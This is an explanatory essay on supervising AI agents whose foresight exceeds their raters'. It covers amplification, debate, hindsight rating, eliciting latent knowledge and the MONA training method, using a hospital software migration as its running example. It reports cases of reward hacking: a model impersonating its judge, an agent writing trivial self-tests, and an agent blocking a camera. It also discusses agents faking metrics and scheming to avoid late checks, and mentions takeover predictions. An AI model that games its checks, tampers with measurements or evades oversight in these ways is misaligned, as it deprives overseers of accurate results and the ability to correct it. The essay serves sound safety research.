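In *amplification*, a person rates the agent's work with the help of many copies of an AI model. According to Longterm Wiki, OpenAI's early work on the method broke complex tasks into simpler subproblems so that an AI system could learn goals that people would otherwise find too hard to evaluate.

The manager might begin by asking how Plan A would affect patients over the next year. One assistant lists the old system's jobs and passes each one to another assistant. The assistant that gets the messaging code finds the reminder routine and asks how many patients it reminds each month and how many of them would have stayed away without a reminder. The booking records show 50 patients a month, and a past failure of the routine suggests that 30% of them would have stayed away. Multiplying the two gives 15 missed check-ups a month, or 180 in the first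 year, which the assistants report to the manager.

If every question splits into five, four levels deep, the assistants answer 625 questions at the bottom while the manager reads five answers at the top. Developers then train the agent on her assisted ratings, and copies of the improved agent become her next assistants. The rater is supposed to stay ahead because many copies work for her for a long time, whereas the agent in training is one copy working briefly.

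That is expensive. If an assisted rating costs ten times as much as producing the action, rating just one action in ten already doubles the cost of running the agent. But even crude help can be useful. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, let people chat with an unreliable language model while they worked on difficult tasks. The people did substantially better than the model did alone, and better than they did without it. ("Scalable oversight" is the usual name for research on supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors.)

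The more serious objection is that some knowledge may not break down into questions at all. A model can learn something in training that resembles an experienced nurse's sense that a patient is about to get worse. An agent might have learned from a vast number of examples that plans like Plan A tend to go badly, without being able to list any reasons. The manager's assistants may share the hunch, since they are copies of a similar model, but if they can only report that "this will probably go badly," she has no reasons to check.

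She could look at the hunch's track record instead. If similar hunches had been right about 80% of past plans, she would have good grounds for listening to this one. But whoever kept the record would have counted a plan as a success if it looked like one to them, so a hunch that only predicted which plans would look successful would score as well as one that predicted which plans would succeed. She could also ignore anything she can't follow step by step, but then the agent gets no reward for using some of its best knowledge, and a competitor who accepts hunches may get the more capable agent. Amplification works only if the question-and-answer procedure captures whatever the agent learned in training, and nobody has shown that it does.

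### Two models argue over a plan

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two models argue in front of a rater, and the one that convinces her gets the reward. For Plan A, one model might argue that patients will be fine and the other that some will come to harm. The critic points to the reminder routine, and the defender replies that the new system also sends reminders. The critic answers that it sends them only for booked appointments, not for test results that need a second look. The manager can then check the new system's settings to see which model is right.

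Debate can bring out the arguments against an action because the critic, unlike an agent defending its own plan, gets more reward by mentioning the reminder routine. It also saves the manager work, because the two models follow a single line of disagreement until they reach one narrow point. With four levels of questions, she settles that point and never has to look at the other 624.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues describe a similar exchange about a large change to a program, which ends with the rater checking which version of a software library is installed. These examples work because the rater can settle the argument by checking a present fact. Only some disagreements about consequences can be settled this way. If the two models give different answers about whether the reception staff will cope with the new screens by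 March, the manager can't find out by opening a menu, so she has to decide which of two plausible accounts to believe.

### A flaw that nobody can locate

The two primes also cause a problem for debate. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the 600-digit product is prime. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the claim is false, but the test doesn't find a factor. The dishonest debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false but can't tell which, and has to choose one to challenge. Nine times out of ten, it challenges a true claim and loses. If it challenges the false one, the opponent splits that range into ten and the honest debater has to guess again.

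Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had arisen unplanned in debate experiments. Forecasts seem especially open to the problem. The case for Plan A might consist of 1,000 small claims, each of the form "the hospital won't need this old routine." Two models with wide experience of old software may both be nearly certain that at least one of the claims is wrong. If the critic has to name the wrong one and can't, the manager sees no flaw in the argument and approves the plan.

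Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into a few subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels the estimator's probability as too high or too low. The models repeat this with that subclaim, and so on, until they reach one small enough for a person to judge. If the prover labeled the direction of the estimator's error correctly, its reward increases with the size of that error.

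With the ten ranges, the estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably pick a true claim, and the estimator's probability will be off by only 0.1. After another split, it will be off by about 0.01. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw where neither side can find it.

The proof that an honest prover can still win assumes that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim in its own argument. It also assumes that the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't overturn the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, for some modest number ρ.

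Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that two thirds of published studies support. Reversing the majority would take flaws in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. Because flaws in that quarter are enough to change the answer completely, ρ is 4. By contrast, ρ is 100 for an argument that needs all 100 of its claims to be true. Even if each claim were wrong only 1% of the time, the conclusion could be wrong every time, if no two errors ever coincided.

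"The hospital won't miss any of these 1,000 routines" is a fragile argument. The new rules would count against it, which is the right result for Plan A, but they would also count against a harmless plan whose only defence had the same form. The rules can't distinguish sound fragile arguments from unsound ones, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues would rather reject both.

The result has other limits. It guarantees good incentives on average, not the right verdict in each debate. The estimator's computing needs include a factor that rises steeply with the number of subclaims in a round, from about 33,000 for five subclaims to about a billion for ten. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version repairs with a new definition of stability. The paper is purely theoretical and includes no experiments on language models.

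For forecasts, the most troubling assumption may be that the person judging the smallest claim at the end is correct. If the manager is wrong about how patients behave, her mistake will still determine the result, even when the argument is broken into smaller pieces. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the problems they leave for later work.

### What happened when weak judges heard critics

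Debate has been tested extensively in experiments. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker language models judge stronger models' arguments about reading passages, mathematics, code, logic and images. Debate beat *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that the researchers pick at random, on every type of task. But consultancy is a weak baseline because half the consultants defend wrong answers. According to later researchers, the same study found no consistent advantage for debate over letting the judge answer alone, unless the debaters could see information the judge couldn't.

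Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran a fairer comparison in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. In the version without a critic, the proposer defends an answer it chose itself. The score averages the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

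| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from adding the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the instructions |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) |

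In the pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the pairs where it failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking once a critic was present. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those reached with one. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, but both conditions are plausible, and a developer could test for them before relying on debate.

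Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, and approving a wrong solution is the mistake that matters most when approval becomes a reward. A single critique worked as well as a full debate. This agrees with earlier work on *model critics*, models that point out flaws for a person or another model to consider. As Elasky and colleagues recount, William Saunders and colleagues in 2022 and Nat McAleese and colleagues in 2024 found that model-written critiques helped people spot flaws in summaries and code, though the critiques sometimes described problems that didn't exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models write better critiques but produce work that is harder to critique, so a better critic doesn't automatically mean a smaller forecast gap.

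### Training against a critic

A judge that does better in a single test may still fail when a training process searches for its weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested a judge under such training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI rater.) They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as its judge. The researchers used the correct answers only to monitor the training and never showed them to the judge.

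Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. It had learned to add remarks impersonating the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its answers before training was a third complete. When the same model also played a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that the answer was wrong, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and wouldn't know when to stop training.

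Without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. They think current models will learn to exploit the judge unless they are constrained.

They also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and restricting it to very short replies. The critic then began bluffing and made up quotations from the answer it was attacking. Letting the answer's author reply raised accuracy close to what the stronger judge had achieved with one critique. Such replies had not helped in Elasky and colleagues' tests, but the critic in those tests was not trained to win.

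In a more discouraging side experiment, the researchers rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever way it went. The model could learn to tell right answers from wrong ones accurately, but it was slow to get better at persuading the judge. The hospital manager faces the same problem, because an adviser can know the answer and be unable to get it across.

### Human judges

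Most of these judges were language models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also used human judges, with 507 participants across five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

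Judges picked the correct statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single model argued for one side, accuracy did not really change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate did move people toward the truth, but with only two statements to choose from, 57.6% is less than eight points better than chance. The best arrangement, a weighted combination of several people's votes, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. A developer who used even those verdicts as rewards would reward the wrong side about a third of the time.

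Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. These mixed results are a problem for developers, because only AI judges are cheap enough to use throughout training.

### When the overseer falls further behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight holds up as the difference in ability grows. They rated models on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games out of eleven. They pitted models against each other in four games where one side tries to get something past the other, and fitted curves relating success at each game to general ability.

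They used those curves to estimate how often a chain of overseers would succeed. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then counts as trusted and oversees the next, and the chain succeeds only if every step does. For a total difference of 400 points, the estimated success rate in debate was 51.7%, the highest of the four games, but a debate judge who guesses is right 50% of the time. In the other three games, where guessing hardly ever works, the estimates ran from 9.4% to 13.5%. The rates generally fell as the difference grew beyond 400 points.

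The slopes of the debate curves are more encouraging than the estimate. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. If that held for stronger models, a gain in the rater's capability would help oversight more than an equal gain in the agent's would hurt it. But it may not hold for models trained to win. Engels and colleagues only instructed their models to win, and Wen and colleagues found that training made wrong programs more convincing.

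A weak judge may also need a different kind of help. In *disagreement resolution*, two models work through their differences step by step until they agree. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this method beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but lost to it by 3.7% and 2.8% with stronger ones. The suggested explanation is that a weak judge finds it easier to follow two models toward a consensus than to judge a debate between them. The risk for a forecast is that the two models agree on something false.

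### Known answers and unknown futures

All of these AI experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers can't score a judge without knowing the answers. None asked the judge what an action would cause. Elasky and colleagues hope to use debate for long-term planning eventually, but they tested it on code and logic puzzles. For Kenton and colleagues, the most critical open question is whether their result carries over to work that nobody can check automatically.

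A critic in a mathematics debate can point to a faulty line, and the judge can redo the calculation. A critic of Plan A can similarly point to the reminder routine, and on the evidence so far, a good critic with an attentive judge would have a fair chance of getting that plan rejected. A critic would help the manager less with Plan C if the agent's confidence in the old database and the critic's doubts both came from a feel for thousands of similar systems.

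Argument can sometimes improve people's forecasts. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022) describes a system in which forecasters argue for and against changing a probability, and which blocks forecasts that don't fit the arguments the forecaster has accepted. The researchers used it to simulate debates on four questions from a forecasting website. Accuracy improved on three, with Brier scores 5% to 47% lower. The forecasters had no part in the events they were predicting, and they weren't rewarded for getting their own plans approved.

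## Rating actions after their consequences are known

The manager could avoid forecasting by running a plan for a year and then rating it in hindsight. In the earlier notation, an accurate hindsight rating is R = V, the plan's true value. Then E[R | K_a] = E[V | K_a] = F, so the plan the agent expects to be rated highest is also the one it expects to turn out best, however little the rater knew at the start.

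In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI training should move in this direction. They call the usual method "human prejudgement" and say that in most cases it puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on what an agent can achieve, because the agent can't discover strategies that its raters underrate. Plan C is such a strategy. They would rather reward measured effects, such as exam results for a language tutor or sleep and resting heart rate for a health assistant. People can still supply the measurement. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, which they consider a better guide than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

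### Experts judged by their results

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) uses an economic model to distinguish between an employer seeing the consequences of an expert's decision and seeing the decision itself. In the model, seeing the consequences helps the employer, but seeing the decision as well can make the expert conform.

In his example, the state of the world is equally likely to be red or blue. The expert has a hunch about which it is, makes a choice, and cares only about seeming able. Half of all experts are able. An able expert's hunch is always right when the state is red but is a guess when it is blue. The other experts always guess, so a red hunch is a sign of ability.

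Suppose the employer sees both the choice and the true state, and believes that experts follow their hunches. If the state is red, an expert looks able with probability 2/3 after choosing red and 0 after choosing blue, since an able expert never misses red. If the state is blue, the probability is 1/2 after either choice. Choosing red never looks worse, so experts with a blue hunch choose red too, and the choice is right only half the time. If the employer sees only whether the choice succeeded, experts do best by following their hunches and are right 5/8 of the time.

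Conformity is more tempting when consequences take longer to appear. Prat mentions health-system reform, where the public can read the provisions at once but must wait years to see the effects. In his model, the less likely the employer is to see the consequences, the stronger the case for hiding the decision. He also cites evidence that American pension funds, whose investors discuss strategy with the managers, did worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at yearly returns. This fits the model, but there are other possible explanations.

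For AI training, this suggests that a manager rating Plan A after a year should perhaps look at the results without the write-up. If she also sees the write-up, she might forgive a failed plan because it looked sensible. The parallel is loose, because Prat's expert wants a reputation, while training only adjusts an agent toward higher ratings. The parallel applies to the extent that her rating reflects how competent the agent seems.

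*Costly transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2012) shows that letting an employer see the consequences of an expert's advice can make the expert favour whatever is most likely to prove correct. This hurts the employer when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an old hospital system contains a forgotten routine that patients depend on. Searching for it means a loss of 1 and missing it means a loss of 50, so skipping the search has an expected loss of 5. An expert who wants to be proved right will still say there is nothing to find, and will be right nine times out of ten. A reward based on the size of the loss, rather than on whether the expert was right, would avoid this.

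### How much a finite wait can miss

Nobody can wait for all the consequences of an action. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a rater can miss by stopping after N steps. At each step, things go somewhere between r_min and r_max for the person affected, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. If the rater compares two courses of action after seeing N steps of each, her estimate of the difference in their value is off by at most

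γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

This is the worst case, in which one course of action goes as well as possible at every unseen step and the other as badly as possible. Ordinary RLHF corresponds to N = 0. With the table's reward range of 1, two courses of action can differ by at most 10 when γ is 0.9 and by at most 100 when γ is 0.99.

| Steps seen (N) | Most she can miss, γ = 0.9 | Most she can miss, γ = 0.99 |
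|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 (90% of the largest difference) | 99 (99%) |
| 20 | 1.09 (11%) | 81 (81%) |
| 50 | 0.05 (0.5%) | 60 (60%) |

Waiting 50 steps removes nearly all of the possible error in the γ = 0.9 column and less than half of it in the other. If a step is a month, γ = 0.9 means that harm to a patient two years from now counts for 8% as much as the same harm today. So the bound shrinks quickly partly because the formula gives late harm so little weight. A hospital that cares about its patients in 2036 needs a γ close to 1, and a short wait then does little to reduce the bound.

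Liang and colleagues also calculate how this affects comparisons, using the same kind of formula that links reward models to raters' choices. Suppose one plan is truly better by 0.5, so a fully informed rater would prefer it 62% of the time. With γ = 0.9, a rater with 20 steps of hindsight is guaranteed only to prefer it between 36% and 83% of the time, so she could still favour the worse plan. With 50 steps, the range narrows to between 61% and 63%.

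The proof assumes that the rater sees the N steps accurately. It doesn't cover outcomes that nobody recorded or that the agent disguised.

### What waiting costs

When results arrive within minutes, as when a program crashes, developers can wait for them. The delay is longest for pension advice, public policy and hospital systems, which are also the cases where a rater most needs help with foresight. If each round of training needed a year of results, ten rounds would take ten years. Developers could use an early sign instead, such as the number of bookings in the first month, but then someone has to predict whether it reflects the later outcome.

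It can also be hard to tell what caused an outcome. Suppose Plan A causes 180 missed check-ups a year, and the yearly total varies between similar hospitals with a standard deviation of 400 for unrelated reasons. About 40 hospitals would have to run Plan A, and another 40 a different plan, before the difference reached twice its standard error. Even then, the result would be a single number for all of the plan's thousands of changes, and it would not show that one deleted routine caused the missed check-ups. This random variation does average out over enough hospitals, unlike the managers' shared bias.

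Producing the data would have harmed patients at some of those 40 hospitals. An agent learns from the low rating only after somebody has carried out the bad plan, and a patient whose illness went untreated for a year may not recover. Liang and colleagues used simulated outcomes in their shopping experiments partly for this reason. But a simulator reveals the missed check-ups only if it includes the reminder routine, which the manager doesn't know about. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long processes with many stages.

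An action can also distort the record used to rate it. Suppose the routine that sent the reminders also counted overdue patients. Once Plan A removes the routine, the count falls to zero, and a reward based on that count would favour the plan.

### An advertisement that changes the judge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a viewer who watches a ten-second advertisement made by a brilliant marketer whose only aim is to increase the number of paperclips. Five years later, the viewer has decided that paperclips are wonderful and spends her time making them. If she now rates the decision to show her the advertisement, she approves of it. She has seen all the consequences accurately, and waiting another five years wouldn't help.

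She would have refused a life devoted to paperclips if someone had asked her beforehand. But if someone had only asked her to choose among advertisements, she would have had no reason to object to this one, because she couldn't tell what any of them would do to her. Rating the advertisements in advance therefore protects her only if somebody also tells her what each one would do.

Silver and Sutton's proposal is open to the same problem. They would let feedback from users, such as how satisfied they are, adjust which measurements an agent pursues, and they expect this to identify and correct misalignment. This may work for a fitness assistant that rewards the wrong kind of exercise, but an assistant that changed what its users wanted would also change the feedback meant to correct it.

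### Predicting from experience and judging in advance

A hybrid method separates predicting what will happen from judging whether it is good. A model learns from experience what follows from various actions. When the agent proposes a new action, the model predicts the outcome, and a person judges that outcome before the agent acts.

In the main example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for its owner to follow. For each possible sequence of actions, a predictor works out what the security camera would show. The owner judges the predicted videos, and the system carries out the sequence whose video looks best.

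At the hospital, the predictor might have learned from the records of several hundred earlier system changes. Given Plan A and the old code, it predicts that 15 more patients a month will miss a check-up. The manager doesn't have to know that the routine exists. She only has to decide how much she minds the missed check-ups, which she can do right away. Training rewards the predictor for accuracy, not for pleasing her. Because she judges the plan before it starts, it can't change her standards first.

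She still sees only what the predictor was trained to predict. If the hospital's records never tracked missed check-ups, its predictions won't include them. In the vault, a thief could put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and an accurate predictor would then predict a reassuring video. Christiano and colleagues wrote the report mainly to find a way to extract information that such a predictor has but the video doesn't show.

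The manager may also fail to understand the future she is shown, for example because its technology and customs are unfamiliar. If she relies instead on whether the people in it say they are content, her rating has the same weakness as judging afterwards, because the paperclip maker is content too.

### Letting each year's people judge only the next

Christiano proposes that people judge only the near future. Someone in 2026 may have no idea whether life in 2036 is going well, but she can probably tell whether 2027 looks all right, meaning that people are safe, eating normally and free to think things over. People in 2027 then judge 2028, and so on. *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a version with 24-hour steps, in which each person decides which of her possible future selves to trust with the next choice.

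The AI has to predict what these later people would say, since they don't exist yet when it acts. Christiano and colleagues don't expect it to predict these people's opinions in detail. They want it to keep people safe, preserve their options, and leave difficult questions until people have worked out the answers. They also separate the people who judge a future from the people who live in it, so that making the inhabitants easy to please doesn't improve that future's rating.

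Small errors can still accumulate. If each year's judges had a 1% chance of approving a change for the worse that nobody later reversed, the chance of at least one such change over 50 years would be about 40%. Christiano admits the process is a bit scary, but thinks it is no worse than how people already live, each making choices that shape who they will be next year.

The paperclip advertisement is dangerous even to this chain, because no single day or year of the viewer's change looks wrong. The report's suggested defence is to compare many possible futures, which doesn't require working out how the advertisement changed her. Suppose she could have watched any of 1,000 advertisements that seemed equally good to her beforehand. If 999 of the resulting selves think a life of making paperclips is a bad outcome, the AI system should follow their judgment.

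Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample to their own idea. Suppose most mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, and only ordinary air keeps them sane. A majority vote across all possible atmospheres would then favor the judgments of people who had gone mad. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give extra weight to conditions similar to the ones humans are adapted to. They call the general approach their best guess and say it needs much more work. That seems fair, since it also requires an AI system that can predict what would have happened in futures that never occur.

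### What late corrections may teach

A company is more likely to take the simpler approach of rating an agent on quick results, discovering some failures months later, and training the agent not to repeat them. Christiano warned about this in a discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay.

Christiano's example is an agent that writes software for a business and is rewarded based on the first hour of user reports and server measurements. Training then favours good code, but also code that hides complaints or fakes the measurements. He guessed there was a 40% chance that such tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time. If the company later finds the fakes and penalises them, the agent may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that the company will eventually discover. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to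 scheming* makes the same point about lying and stealing, where a penalty for the act looks identical to a penalty for getting caught.

To avoid eventual discovery, an agent has to care about what happens well after the first hour. Christiano imagines that 5% of AI systems have long-term goals and 95% have short-term ones. Suppose the late checks remove 90% of the short-term systems, which take any quick opportunity to cheat, but only 10% of the long-term ones, which are more careful. The long-term systems then make up 32% of those left after one round and 81% after two. The removal rates are invented, and real training adjusts a system instead of discarding it, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the exact figures. The checks select for systems that plan around the company's investigations, even though the company wanted help with short tasks.

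Cold Takes' *Appendices* is more pessimistic. It predicts that if developers keep training ever more powerful agents on human feedback and automated rewards, AI systems will eventually take over, even if the developers test for unintended behaviour and change the training to eliminate it.

Edelman replied that companies would have to ignore the danger Christiano was describing. Hiding every trace of tampering is extremely difficult, so some of the damage would show, and most of it would fall on the company using the agent. He compared this to employing a dishonest worker or keeping sloppy accounts, which businesses take expensive steps to avoid. Carbon emissions are different because most of the harm falls on other people.

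OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, which supports Edelman up to a point, but flattery is easy to see and users complained about it in public. Christiano agreed that tampering would probably hurt profits. He worried that a company can quickly train away any problem common enough to hurt profits, without learning whether the agent has stopped tampering or is doing it more carefully. Another participant compared this to the overuse of antibiotics, where each prescription helps the patient but contributes to resistant bacteria that can harm everyone.

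The disagreement is partly about what companies do after they notice failures. Edelman's argument makes it likely that they will act, but the selection effect comes specifically from feeding the discovered failures back into training. A company could instead keep some of its late checks out of training and use them only to measure how often the agent tampers. Christiano thought developers could probably find out by experiment whether their models had really stopped tampering, if they were organised enough to try.

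## Limiting the agent to plans its rater can foresee

When developers rate an agent on later results, every earlier step that helped produce them gets some of the credit, including steps whose purpose nobody else understood. Developers can withhold that credit. The agent may still foresee more than its rater, but training then doesn't reward it for using that foresight to set up its own later steps.

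In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimisation is short-sighted because training credits each step only with the reward for that step. The approval is far-sighted because the rater judges in advance how useful the step will be later. MONA is meant to keep the agent within the set of plans that a rater can judge, while debate and amplification are meant to enlarge that set.

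The idea goes back to Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for *approval-directed agents*. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer, after careful thought, would rate each possible action, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. In chess, it would choose moves that the overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. The less able of the agent and the overseer therefore limits how good the agent's decisions can be. Christiano thought this limit worth accepting because mistakes should do less damage. Careless ratings would produce a mediocre agent, whereas a wrongly specified goal could produce one that works against its users and hides its mistakes.

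### Which rewards count towards a step

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the first action with the highest expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ the reward for the second, and γ sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces all the later rewards with A₁, the rater's approval of the first step:

r₁ + A₁

The same rule applies at every later step.

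Suppose the hospital has chosen Plan B, and the agent is about to move the first clinic. It writes the checklist that the hospital will use to test the new system, then sets the system up. The manager can see whether each item on a checklist makes sense, but she is worse at noticing what is missing.

| Checklist | Manager's approval | Later reward for passing it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
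| Short | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

If later rewards count in full, ordinary training favours the short checklist, because even a poor system can pass it. MONA favours the thorough one, because only the 0.8 and the 0.7 count towards that choice. The agent may know that the short checklist would be easier to pass, but it gets no extra reward for acting on that knowledge.

In practice, developers split each recorded attempt into single steps, add the rater's approval to each step's reward, and run a standard training algorithm on those steps.

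MONA does not affect the choice among Plans A, B and C, because proposing a plan is a single step and the manager still gives Plan A 0.90. MONA bases the reward on the rater's forecast by design, so it protects the hospital only from reward hacking that takes several steps.

### What the agent has reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about this using a diagram in which arrows run from each action to whatever it affects. An agent has a *control incentive* over something if it could get more reward by controlling that thing directly. Tom Everitt and colleagues had already shown that an agent has such an incentive wherever a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards that action.

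In ordinary training, the choice of checklist affects the state of the project, and each state affects both the next state and a reward. All of those rewards count towards the choice of checklist, so the agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward.

Under MONA, the checklist still affects everything that follows, but only the immediate reward and the approval count towards choosing it. The agent has a control incentive over those two and over the state its action immediately produces, but not over later states or rewards.

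Because the approval is on that list, the agent still gains by persuading the manager that a bad step is a good one. The theorem also concerns incentives, which don't fully determine what an agent will do. An agent might take the first step of a hack because the step looked good for other reasons, and then be able to take the second. It might also have picked up goals elsewhere in its training.

An agent can also earn more reward by looking less far ahead. In one small decision problem that Farquhar and colleagues constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91 because it pursues a second step that looks better but leads to a bad third one.

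An agent trained this way can still do better than its rater would. Suppose an expert's approval of each action equals the reward she would go on to collect if she took over after it. At every step, the agent then picks the action that would let her collect the most reward, which she might not have found herself. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this agent collects at least as much reward as the expert from any starting point. If the approval instead reflects how well the best possible agent would continue, MONA finds the best possible policy. Both results require accurate approval of every action the agent could take, which the hospital manager can't provide.

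### Programs checked by the agent's own tests

The first experiment resembles the checklist example. Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller language models, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests on whether each was valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers kept aside a better set of tests to measure how good the programs really were.

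Both training methods used the same rewards. They differed only in whether the reward for the program also counted towards writing the tests. Across ten training runs with each method, ordinary training reached a higher measured reward, but MONA produced programs that did better on the held-out tests.

Under ordinary training, the programs improved at first. After about 500 training steps, the agent began writing one trivial test and repeating it ten times. For a problem that asked for a function to sort a list, its test used the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned the list unchanged. Ten copies of a correct test scored as well as ten different ones, so the repetition didn't lower the agent's score at the first step. The agent trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It had also tried easy tests during training, but its training never credited those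 tests with the later reward for passing them.

The setup was partly artificial. Gemini already wrote good code, so the researchers left room for improvement by instructing it to act as a bad programmer. They believe this subtly affected what it tried during training. The task also had only two steps, the fewest at which the methods can differ. In a similar two-step study of loan decisions, ordinary training, but not MONA, led the model to rely on applicants' nationality, which the researchers wanted it to ignore.

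### Blocking the camera

To study longer tasks, Farquhar and colleagues used a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent gets one point for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. The agent loses 0.01 points per step and a game lasts at most 50 steps, so it always loses less from the extra steps than it gains from the second box.

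The researchers varied the *optimisation horizon*, the number of steps whose rewards count towards an action. A horizon of one step gives MONA, and a horizon as long as the game gives ordinary training. At horizons in between, training counts the rewards for the next few steps, then adds the rater's approval of the position the agent reaches. They calculated the approval from a policy that plays as intended, then added random noise to imitate a rater with poorer foresight.

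With perfect approval, the agent played as intended at a horizon of one step, and longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. With noisier approval, it needed a longer horizon to play well. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers found a horizon that gave strong play and no hacking. Longer horizons were also safe when the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera. But a developer with a real task wouldn't know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

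The agent hacked more with very noisy approval than with no approval, although it needed a longer horizon to solve the task without approval.

In another test, training started from an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA removed the habit in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the game. The agent already knew the trick and stopped using it because MONA no longer rewarded the first move, so MONA's success in this test didn't depend on keeping the agent from discovering the trick.

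### A rater that has to learn

The approval in the camera game came from a policy that already encoded the right way to play. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Nathan Heath (2026), an independent researcher, replaced that policy with a rater that learned from examples. One simple model estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended play, and another estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

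| Training | Hacked | Played as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The comparison is less informative than it looks. The first two rows use data released by Farquhar and colleagues, from runs of about a million training steps. Heath's best run had 1,536 steps, roughly 650 times fewer, and most of the setups ran only once. An agent that usually fails at the game has few chances to cheat. Heath acknowledges that the learned rater may have been too weak to teach the agent anything coherent, and that longer training could have either improved its play or brought back the hack.

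### When the approval depends on what happens

A developer might hope to improve the approval by checking where each step leads. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan study. After the agent's first step, a separate model that was no longer learning finished the task, and the resulting score became the approval for that step.

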